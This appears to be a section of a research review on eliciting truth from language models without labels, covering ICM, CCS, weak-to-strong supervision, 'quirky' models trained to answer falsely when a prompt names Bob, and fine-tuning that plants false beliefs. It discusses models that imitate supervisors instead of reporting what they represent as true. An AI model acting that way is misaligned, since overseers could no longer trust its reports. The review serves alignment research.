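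In bootstrapped prompting, the model first labels some examples with a plain prompt. Eight of these, half labeled true and half false, go into a prompt for labeling new examples, which then go into a longer prompt of up to 128 examples. With a consistency check between rounds, this closed 83–100% of the gap. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on such labels closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuning.

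These results show that the benchmarks were not very demanding. Once the model understood the task, its first answers were mostly good enough to build on, so ICM's high scores are little evidence that a search for coherence would choose truth over a strong rival feature. The results do not show that predictability is useless, because each round of bootstrapping chooses the labels that the previous ones make likely, which tends to raise mutual predictability without measuring it.

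The match with correct labels also depended on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples for each task. Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, and fine-tuning on correct labels then gained roughly 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. They think that longer training on correct labels teaches the model something new instead of only eliciting what it already knows. They did not test ICM itself at this size.

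ICM required too much computation for that. Each step recalculates the probability of every label, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Their attempt to reproduce ICM on Alpaca ended worse than the one on gender. Accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. If the coherence score kept rising during the fall, the search had found a labeling that was more coherent but less accurate. They did not report the score, and a fault in the code or settings could also explain the drop. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

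They also found that a probe borrowing ICM's idea of predicting each label from the others performed about as well as CCS. On activations, mutual predictability seems to reward a wide margin between "true" and "false" examples, much as CCS's confidence term does. This weakens the hope that mutual predictability avoids the problems of CCS, at least for probes.

Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful base models, because some human beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong. Canavan and colleagues later replaced ICM with bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute, in the tests with rival features described earlier. It was robust to some of those features but not others.

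### Coherence as likelihood

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set, which is the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. ICM's mutual predictability differs only in that the model predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones.

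Their example involves two questions, which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Suppose 30% of people use mayonnaise on both, and the other 70% split evenly among four combinations without mayonnaise (17.5% each). Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, so it is the most coherent pair of answers.

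The same arithmetic applies to beliefs. If 30% of writers share one connected set of myths, and the other 70% are mostly right but make different mistakes, the myths could be the most common complete set of answers. Scattered errors favor the truth when a model predicts one answer at a time, as in the earlier experiments with random errors, but they can make the truth harder to recognize as a single stance when the model scores the whole set.

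Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about accuracy. Suppose that developers have N correct labels and choose the set of answers that best balances agreement with those labels against coherence. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2 × (bits needed to describe the true answers) + 1.44

The number of bits is the negative of the truth's coherence, so it is small if the model assigns the true answers high probability. With 10,000 labels and δ = 5%, the theorem guarantees about 80% accuracy if the true answers take 100 bits and about 37% if they take 1,000. The guarantee should be strongest for pretrained models because they are trained on the most text and so should describe the true answers in the fewest bits.

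The proof has two limits when applied to ICM. First, it assumes correct labels, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining text serves the same purpose, and they support this with a heuristic argument. Second, they define accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from whatever process generated the data, which for a language model is people writing text. A better text predictor is therefore a better guide to what people write, but it is a better guide to the truth only on subjects where what people write is mostly true.

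They reject the objection that coherence could lead to a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model already makes most false systems unlikely, and that stronger reasoning will expose inconsistencies that are harder to find. But they concede that the truth must be more coherent than the average set of answers the model would produce, or the method may settle on a coherent falsehood. Even that condition looks too weak for a search without labels, because the search picks the most coherent set it can find, so the truth has to be more coherent than every alternative.

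### What a better predictor would find

The earlier example of three kinds of writer (70% informed, 20% believers in myths and 10% a fictional character) shows how scale might affect this contest. This version uses twenty statements, five for each combination of the myths being right or wrong and the character being right or wrong. The table gives scores in bits for three ways of labeling all twenty, and scores closer to zero are better.

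| The labels follow | Coherence if the model cannot identify the writer | Coherence if it can | Mutual predictability if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | −4.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The myths | −21.1 | −2.3 | 0 |
| The character's views | −26.9 | −3.3 | 0 |

A model that cannot identify the writer gives each label a probability equal to the share of writers who would choose it. Every label on which the myths are wrong adds to the myths' deficit, so the deficit of 16 bits would grow with the number of statements. A model that can identify the writer predicts, after only a few labels, that the rest will follow the same stance. The probability of the whole set is then the share of documents that such writers produce, which is 0.7 for the facts and 0.2 for the myths. The deficit shrinks to 1.8 bits, regardless of the number of statements.

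In that case, ICM's own measure gives the stances the same score. The model can tell from nineteen labels whether the writer is informed or deluded, and it predicts the twentieth with certainty either way. The result would then depend on where the search starts. In this example, getting better at inferring who is writing removes most or all of truth's advantage. Greater knowledge could instead increase that advantage, by making the true labels more predictable where a smaller model was only guessing.

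Real models lie between these extremes, and one test by Wen and colleagues gives a rough idea of where. They started the search on TruthfulQA with labels that were all wrong. Accuracy dropped only moderately, since the search corrected many of the early errors. The model evidently did not treat the wrong labels as a false stance to continue. But this was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a larger one might follow its examples more faithfully. Repeating the test at several sizes would take little compute compared with most of the experiments described so far.

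Qiu and colleagues report mixed results from experiments they call preliminary. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard math problems and, on request, incorrect but convincing ones. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. The honest solutions scored higher on how much solutions to about five related problems helped predict each other. But GPT-5 was not told to make its false solutions fit together, which favored the honest ones. The result is similar to the advantage that truth has over random errors, and it doesn't show what would happen with a consistent false system.

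Another experiment varied the size of the model that measures coherence. Qiu and colleagues took eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions, calculated their coherence under Qwen3 models of different sizes, and compared it with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. The match between coherence and ratings changed most favorably with size for base models, less so for models trained on reasoning problems, and least favorably for chat models. This supports the idea that coherence under a larger base model is a better guide to quality. But the ratings measure what voters prefer, which is one of the features that could compete with truth, and eight chatbots is a small sample for a correlation.

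Pursuing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revise its answers to GSM8K problems based on its other answers. Some runs collapsed, which they attribute to answers that were highly coherent but often wrong. Mixing in answers from the original prompt made the runs more stable, and accuracy then rose from 25% to 36% over forty rounds.

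Qiu and colleagues found a different kind of drift with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones. Over 2,048 rounds of revision, the science answers moved toward the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed. By the end, the model called photosynthesis a "sacred invitation". The researchers say they chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and that two others gave less consistent results. Still, the answers converged on the emotional persona, even though it was less common at the start and less suited to science.

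### ICM on values and personas

Later work has used ICM to recover stances other than truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that starts with a persona mentioned in the user's request, such as a nationality or political affiliation, and gathers survey questions, pairs of responses or proposed answers that bear on the persona's values. ICM then chooses the labels that best fit the persona's overall outlook, and the labeled items become examples in the prompt for the final answer. The method assumes that a base model represents many coherent sets of values and that naming a persona is enough to direct the search to one of them. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues predicted, but here it is intended.

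Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, apply ICM to three sets of moral questions to test whether base models have a capacity for moral reasoning that developers can bring out without human supervision. Part of their motivation is that people disagree about moral frameworks and bring their own biases to the labels. But the answer key for a moral benchmark also records what some group of people judged to be right. High accuracy would show that ICM had recovered that group's stance, but not whether a different stance was nearly as coherent.

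Neither project tests ICM on questions where a factual answer competes with a popular false one. That test would need a prompt that names no persona, so that the model's own probabilities determine which stance the search finds.

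## Models trained to hold or copy a second stance

In the experiments described so far, researchers either wrote a rival to truth into the prompt or relied on whatever rivals the model had learned from its training text. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gives them more control. They can train a model to follow a false rule they chose, so they know which answers come from the truth and which from the rule. In another design, they train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and check whether it picks up the weaker model's mistakes.

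### A model that answers wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer the same yes/no questions in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a false rule when it mentioned Bob. This Alice is a different character from the one who never calls anything a company.

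Bob's rules imitate mistakes a person might make. He accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, so he thinks 27 + 38 is 75. He believes a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and that a movie or product review is positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. Each rule gives a definite answer to every question, so Bob's answers form a coherent stance that passes the negation check.

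Mallen and colleagues did this for 12 tasks on each of eight base models, producing 96 fine-tuned models. Six of the base models were Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used a fine-tuning method that changes the weights only slightly, to preserve most of what the models had already learned.

They also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the numbers or the population of the city. In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles the position of developers who can check only easy answers and can't trust the model's answers to hard questions.

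### How much of the truth the probes found

The models still encoded the truth when they answered as Bob. A probe trained on correct labels had an AUROC of about 0.86 on Bob's prompts and 0.87 on Alice's (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Finding the truth without correct labels for Bob's prompts is harder.

To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues calculated the share of a gap that it recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

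The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to give Bob's answers. It averaged 0.53 on the hard questions. The ceiling, 0.87, is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would therefore recover half of the gap. The table gives averages over the models and tasks.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's questions, tested on Bob's | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | Trained on all questions, tested on Bob's hard ones |
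|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled, one text per question | 81% | 68% | not applicable |
| Labeled, contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The labeled probes are standard linear ones. CCS and PCA used labels only to settle which end of their scale meant "true".

The first two columns are encouraging because even CCS and PCA recovered more than half of the gap on questions that were harder than any in the probe's training set and that the model was answering wrongly. The model was about to give Bob's answer, so a critic's worry that label-free probes only find the answer a model is about to give does not hold in this setting.

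The last column is the most relevant to unsupervised elicitation. CCS needs no labels, so a developer could train it directly on the hard questions, which is supposed to be its advantage over a labeled probe. But training it on those questions made it much worse. Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised, and that their real strength is a tendency to find features that work the same way for both names.

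The experiment shows that the truth was often not the most salient feature in the mixed data, but it does not show which feature replaced it. A recovery of 15% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, which a probe could get by partly following Bob's rule or by following something unrelated to either stance. The result also varied by task. Training on all the questions made almost no difference to CCS on squaring numbers, but it lowered CCS's recovery from 35% to −4% on judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

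The methods that don't use labels were also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues varied the phrasing of the questions in an experiment with Mistral 7B, CCS went from recovering 67% of the gap to none of it, even though it trained only on Alice's easy questions. PCA fell from 59% to 6%, while the labeled contrast-pair probe fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52% and PCA to 64%. When PCA trained on all the data, the added question raised its recovery from 35% with the original wording to 67%. As in the tests on common misconceptions, asking plainly for the facts made truth easier to find without labels.

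### Bob's stance in Alice's prompts

Before the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three ways a model might represent the two characters. It might represent each character's answers only when the prompt mentions that character. It might represent both sets of answers all the time. Or, in what they called the "chameleon" hypothesis, it might always represent the truth, or the views of some typical person, and adjust its output to suit the character.

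Probes trained on Alice's answers mostly still gave correct answers when the prompt named Bob, which rules out a strict version of the first idea. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not simply match the model's output when the prompt named Alice. This suggests that the model still represented some of Bob's rule even when it did not need it, and favors the second idea over the third.

If so, a model can hold a false stance alongside the truth across prompts. That supports Farquhar and colleagues' view that a probe could find other stances, but it is compatible with Burns's hypothesis if such stances are few. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that a base model represents, in most contexts, what Jennifer Aniston knows. They suggest testing how many characters a model can represent at once by varying the number of characters in the fine-tuning data and how often each appears.

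### Layers and sizes

Which character a probe followed depended on the layer. Early layers contained little information about either set of answers. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's answers usually tracked the truth for both names, but in later layers they sometimes switched to whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of its advantage at the best layer. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.88. CCS and PCA rarely switched to following the output, so the choice of layer mattered less for them, but they were less accurate.

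The share of the gap that probes recovered rose with the capability of the base model. Six of the models come from one family and learned the same false rules, so this result comes closest to the comparison missing for rival stances written into prompts. However, Mallen and colleagues averaged the trend over all the probing methods, most of which use labels. Labeled probes could have produced the whole increase, so the trend is weak evidence that truth stands out more when there are no labels.

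They also built a detector that learns the normal pattern of a probe's outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94 for the labeled probes and 0.90 for CCS, and its performance varied little between models. Such a detector can flag that a model is answering unusually, but it cannot supply the right answer.

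### A strong student and a weak supervisor

In the second design, the errors come from another model rather than from a rule that researchers wrote, as Bob's did. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used small models to stand in for human supervisors and large models for superhuman models.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and calculated how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and this copy the student recovered. The models were base models related to GPT-4, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

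Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, students trained by the weakest supervisors recovered more than 20% of the gap, and larger students recovered more. But on chess puzzles, larger students recovered less, and when predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. The effect of scale therefore already depended on the task in 2023, with models that are now several generations old.

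### Copying errors or recovering the truth

Accuracy alone does not show whether a student learned to copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and the supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, the supervisor is right on 70 of them, and the student agrees with it on 80. The student can agree with at most 70 correct answers, so it must share at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 errors, and it could share all 30.

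| Agrees where the supervisor is right (of 70) | Agrees where the supervisor is wrong (of 30) | Student's correct answers | Share of gap recovered if the ceiling is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 90 | 100% |
| 65 | 15 | 80 | 50% |
| 60 | 20 | 70 | 0% |
| 56 | 24 | 62 | −40% |
| 50 | 30 | 50 | −100% |

In the first row, the student keeps everything the supervisor got right and corrects 20 of the supervisor's errors. In the last row, it copies all the errors and rejects 20 correct answers. In the fourth row, it agrees 80% of the time whether or not the supervisor is right, so its disagreements are no better than random. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure agreement separately on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

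Burns and colleagues measured how often student models agreed with the supervisors whose labels they were trained on. Agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, which shows that students shared some of the supervisor's errors. But larger students agreed with the errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them and their training rewarded imitation. Overall agreement also fell with student size in chess and in predicting people's preferences.

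This is some of the best evidence that scale can make a rival stance less attractive, but it has two weaknesses. One is that when the supervisor gets a yes/no question wrong, a student that agrees with it is also wrong, so agreement on errors is the student's error rate on those questions. That rate would fall with size if larger models knew more. A student trained on correct labels would provide a baseline. If it missed 8 of the 30 questions and the student trained on weak labels missed 15, the weak labels would account for only about 7 of the shared errors.

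In chess, larger students agreed with the supervisor less but also recovered less of the performance gap, so lower agreement does not always mean better performance. A chess position has many possible moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's move and choose another bad one. Even on yes/no questions, disagreement helps only when the supervisor is wrong.

Students also drifted toward the errors during training. When the difference in size was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying that point requires correct labels.

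Fine-tuning a large model on a supervisor's flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read with a labeled probe, even though the model's own answers still contained some of the supervisor's errors. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on the original model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on the weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

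### Rewarding the student's own view

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues trained some students on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% probability of being true, but the student leans toward "true". With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. The student learns to be more confident in its own answer instead of moving toward the supervisor's. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student has some time to learn what the task is from the supervisor's labels.

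With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mostly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

The confidence term, like the one in CCS, is not tied to truth. It strengthens whatever the student already leans toward, including any misconception learned from its training text. The same is true of ICM. The gains with GPT-4 show that the student's first inclination was usually correct on these tasks. The method also set the threshold for "true" so that exactly half of each batch passed, which is reasonable only if developers know roughly how many answers should be true.

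### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. GPT-4 had not trained on the outputs of small language models, so it was unlikely to represent their particular mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human text would be very likely to represent human mistakes, and might then learn to imitate its human supervisors, as the human simulator does, instead of reporting what it represents as true.

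They tested an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's verdict to each prompt (for example, "I think this is correct. What do you think?"), which made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy. The student recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and about 5% with the confidence term, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. The 5% figure was uncertain, but the term clearly helped little in most cases.

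In another experiment, they trained linear probes on one model's activations for science questions. When the supervisor's probe used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could imitate it perfectly, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped labels at random, keeping the same error rate, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. This matches the difference Krestnikov found in small models between random errors and a consistent false rule.

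Both experiments support the warning that what a student can imitate matters as much as how strong it is. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors may therefore not carry over to human supervisors.

GPT-4's training text probably included the language tasks or something like them, which is another difference from the superhuman case. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. A weak classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a stronger model, which reached 64.2% and would have reached 74.9% with correct labels. The stronger model therefore closed about 42% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and its own potential accuracy, on a task absent from its pretraining. But it had no reason to represent the classifier's errors either, so the experiment addresses only the objection about training data.

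### Later work on weak supervision

Later research has mostly tried to explain why students outperform their supervisors. Several theories start from the student's inability to fit its supervisor's mistakes, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes in its summary of the field. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

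Misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that vanishes in the ideal case. Whether more disagreement means more improvement depends on ε. In the example with 100 questions, the student disagreed with the supervisor on 20 questions in every row, yet its errors ranged from 10 to 50. If we count wrong answers instead of using the theory's measure of error, ε is twice the number of correct answers the student rejected, which is 0 in the first row and 40 in the last.

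These analyses often assume that the student can represent the right answer, so they explain how it can keep the truth but not why it would favor the truth over another stance it represents equally well. If a larger model fits human errors more closely, misfit shrinks, and so does the improvement the formula can guarantee.

In the analysis in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a supervisor's errors hold the student back when they fall in a region that the student's main features cover and the supervisor's do not. So the student's size matters less than which errors its features can express.

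The amount of weakly labeled data also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and language model experiments that a student trained for too long will overfit to its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger. Results from brief fine-tuning may therefore understate how much a model would eventually copy.

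*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the design on open models, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion and 15 of the original language tasks. It attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy, trained by a supervisor with 70%, might reach 75% because each model correctly answers some questions that the other gets wrong. On this account, the gain depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. The students are too close in size to show a trend with scale.

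Other researchers have tried to filter out bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) checks whether the student already knows the answer before relying on the supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts, from the supervisor's activations, which of its labels are reliable. This could work well when the supervisor is a model, but not when it is a human, who has no activations to read.

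### How deep a trained-in stance goes

Fine-tuning lets researchers know what the rival stance is, but that stance may be weaker than one learned from years of human writing. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural workings and that Bob's rules did not compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. A false rule about city locations also lacks the arguments, examples and believers that a popular misconception has.

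Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give false claims more of this support. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which a claim was true, had a model generate 40,000 varied documents set in that world, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on those documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 claims, from believable events to ones such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law". For comparison, they put similar claims into the prompt or edited the model's weights directly.

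The researchers tested whether the model used each claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for an oven. Claims in the prompt affected the model's work on such tasks, but it often abandoned them in an argument, and its activations for them still differed from those for genuine knowledge. The model mostly kept claims it had learned from documents, both when told to reason from first principles and when debating another model. Linear probes showed that its activations for these claims were similar to those for genuine knowledge, unless the claims contradicted basic knowledge.

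A truth probe used for elicitation could therefore label a plausible trained-in falsehood as true. The falsehood has largely replaced the truth in the model instead of competing with it, so this error would not be a failure of salience. No method that reads only what a model believes could correct it.

The less plausible claims behaved more like a second stance. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Its activations also differed between such claims and genuine knowledge. In these cases the prompt influenced which stance the model expressed, and a probe had some chance of telling the two stances apart.

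These results suggest that a fine-tuned stance can go deep if the training text is varied and detailed and the claim is believable. Many human misconceptions also meet these conditions. But Slocum and colleagues did not vary model size in their main experiments, and they trained in one claim at a time, so they did not test whether larger models keep false systems more separate from the truth.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) replaces the separate training runs with a single one. It trains a small model on documents about thousands of claims, each document preceded by the claim it assumes, so that the model learns to believe whatever claim appears in a marked part of the prompt. Each tenfold increase in the number of training claims raised the model's belief in claims it had never seen by about the same amount. A model like this doesn't need a lasting representation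 of every stance it can adopt, only a general ability to adopt one from the prompt.

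## Comparisons across model sizes

Developers often release one model design in several sizes, called a family, which lets researchers see how activations change as a model grows. In the families tested, probes tend to read both truth and other people's beliefs more accurately from the activations of larger models. Both trends matter for unsupervised elicitation, because whether truth remains the most salient stance depends on which of the two gains more prominence, and probe accuracy is a poor guide to prominence.

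### Truth in three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, they applied PCA to statements such as "fifty-two is larger than seventy-one" together with statements that used "smaller". In the smallest model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the "larger" and "smaller" statements. In the largest model, one direction separated true from false in both sets.

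The result at 13 billion parameters is what one would expect if the most prominent feature were something like "the first number is bigger". That feature matches the truth in statements with "larger" and reverses it in those with "smaller". By 70 billion parameters, a feature that matched the truth in both sets had become more prominent. Since PCA uses no labels, this change is direct evidence that truth gained salience with scale.

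However, a consistency check would have excluded the feature that truth overtook. That feature is whether the first number is bigger, which is the same whether the sentence says "larger" or "smaller", so it cannot give the two sentences opposite labels. A feature that tracks common belief, including popular misconceptions, can pass the check because it can give opposite labels to a statement and its opposite. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they could not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

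Truth could be distinguished from likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. Across negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets of this kind.

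Truth probes also transferred better in the larger models. At 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. This held for all three training methods, including CCS.

A probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. To test whether it does, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved toward "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as in true ones. They also did the reverse with true statements. The table gives the results for probes trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish words.

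| Training method | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, no labels | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Logistic regression, labels | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Difference between the average true and false activations, labels | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The CCS direction had six to seven times as much effect in the larger model, but the direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe with labels, improved just as much. So the gain seems to come from a more general truth direction rather than from CCS getting better at choosing truth over other stances, which were rare in this data.

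The effect of truth directions did not always grow with model size. The direction that the difference method found using statements about cities and their negations already had a strong effect at 13 billion parameters (0.85 and 0.97), and this effect did not grow at 70 billion. The test is also imperfect because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the plain statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction for merely likely text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements.

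### Negated statements

According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023, on empirical and conceptual grounds, that existing probes probably do not measure what a model believes. The main empirical problem was negation, since probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark note that CCS had similar trouble, especially in models that process text from left to right, as nearly all large language models now do.

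Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failure to the models rather than the probes. They trained four types of probe on plain statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded chance (0.5).

| Family | Parameters | Topics passed, base model | Topics passed, after assistant training |
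|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Size and model generation both seem to matter. The 8-billion-parameter model from the later family did as well as the 13-billion-parameter model from the earlier one, and far better than the earlier model of similar size. Within each family, the larger model passed more topics, though in Llama-3.1 the gain was only one topic for the base model and two for the assistant.

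The threshold is also low. Probes performing at chance would pass about three of the six topics on average, and four or more about a third of the time, so passing four is weak evidence unless the AUROC was well above 0.5. Probes at chance would rarely fail all six, so the smallest model's probes had probably learned something that reverses under negation.

Some of these failures may be due to which layer was probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of the assistant-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. The same probes labeled almost all negated statements backwards in layers 4 to 10, but their accuracy recovered in the middle layers.

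They traced the change to two directions, a general one that separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and one that does so for plain statements but reverses for negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share.

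Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its assistant version at layer 13, the layers where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. The results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that a probe at a somewhat later layer might have passed on more topics. If so, the count of topics passed would understate how general truth is in the smaller model, and some of the difference from the 70-billion-parameter model would come from the choice of layer.

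A feature that reverses under negation fails the consistency check, as does "the first number is the bigger one." The work on negation therefore answers much of Levinstein and Herrmann's empirical objection, but it doesn't address other candidate features that pass the check. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, and that this could matter for systems that know more than people.

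### How far the truth direction reaches

Where a consistent direction exists, it can extend well beyond the training data. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. These probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On trivia questions, 55% of Llama's answers were right. A probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right. Putting wrong answers among the examples in the prompt barely affected the probes.

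This last result is also relevant to ICM, which relies on a model reading many examples that may be mislabeled. The truth feature in this model did not simply adopt the pattern of its examples. But Bao and colleagues tested this only at 8 billion parameters and with five examples, three of them wrong.

Probes detect truth less well when the model has to work it out. Poulis and colleagues used statements that exactly two of the cities in a list are in a given country. A probe could do well on two-city lists by checking each city separately, but with five cities the model had to count. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth in the harder task, but along a different direction. Probes also weakened quickly on arithmetic expressions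 with more than one operation.

The truth direction for simple facts also changed when the prompt asked "Is the following correct?", and was nearly at right angles to the direction without the question. With the question included, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts. The four models tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a larger model would have one direction for both retrieved and computed truths. Burns's hypothetical model would need such a direction, because it would have to compute most of the answers that only it could give.

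*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a method that classifies answers using vectors stored in a model's weights, without training a probe. The method did better on larger models than on smaller ones in the same family, which the paper interprets as a sign that truth becomes more pronounced with scale. But larger models also know more of the answers, which would improve the method's results even if truth were no more pronounced. Selecting vectors that correlate with truth presumably still requires some labels.

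A larger model does not make probes robust to every change in the data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 result by Kumar in which changing only the writing style reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance under standard training.

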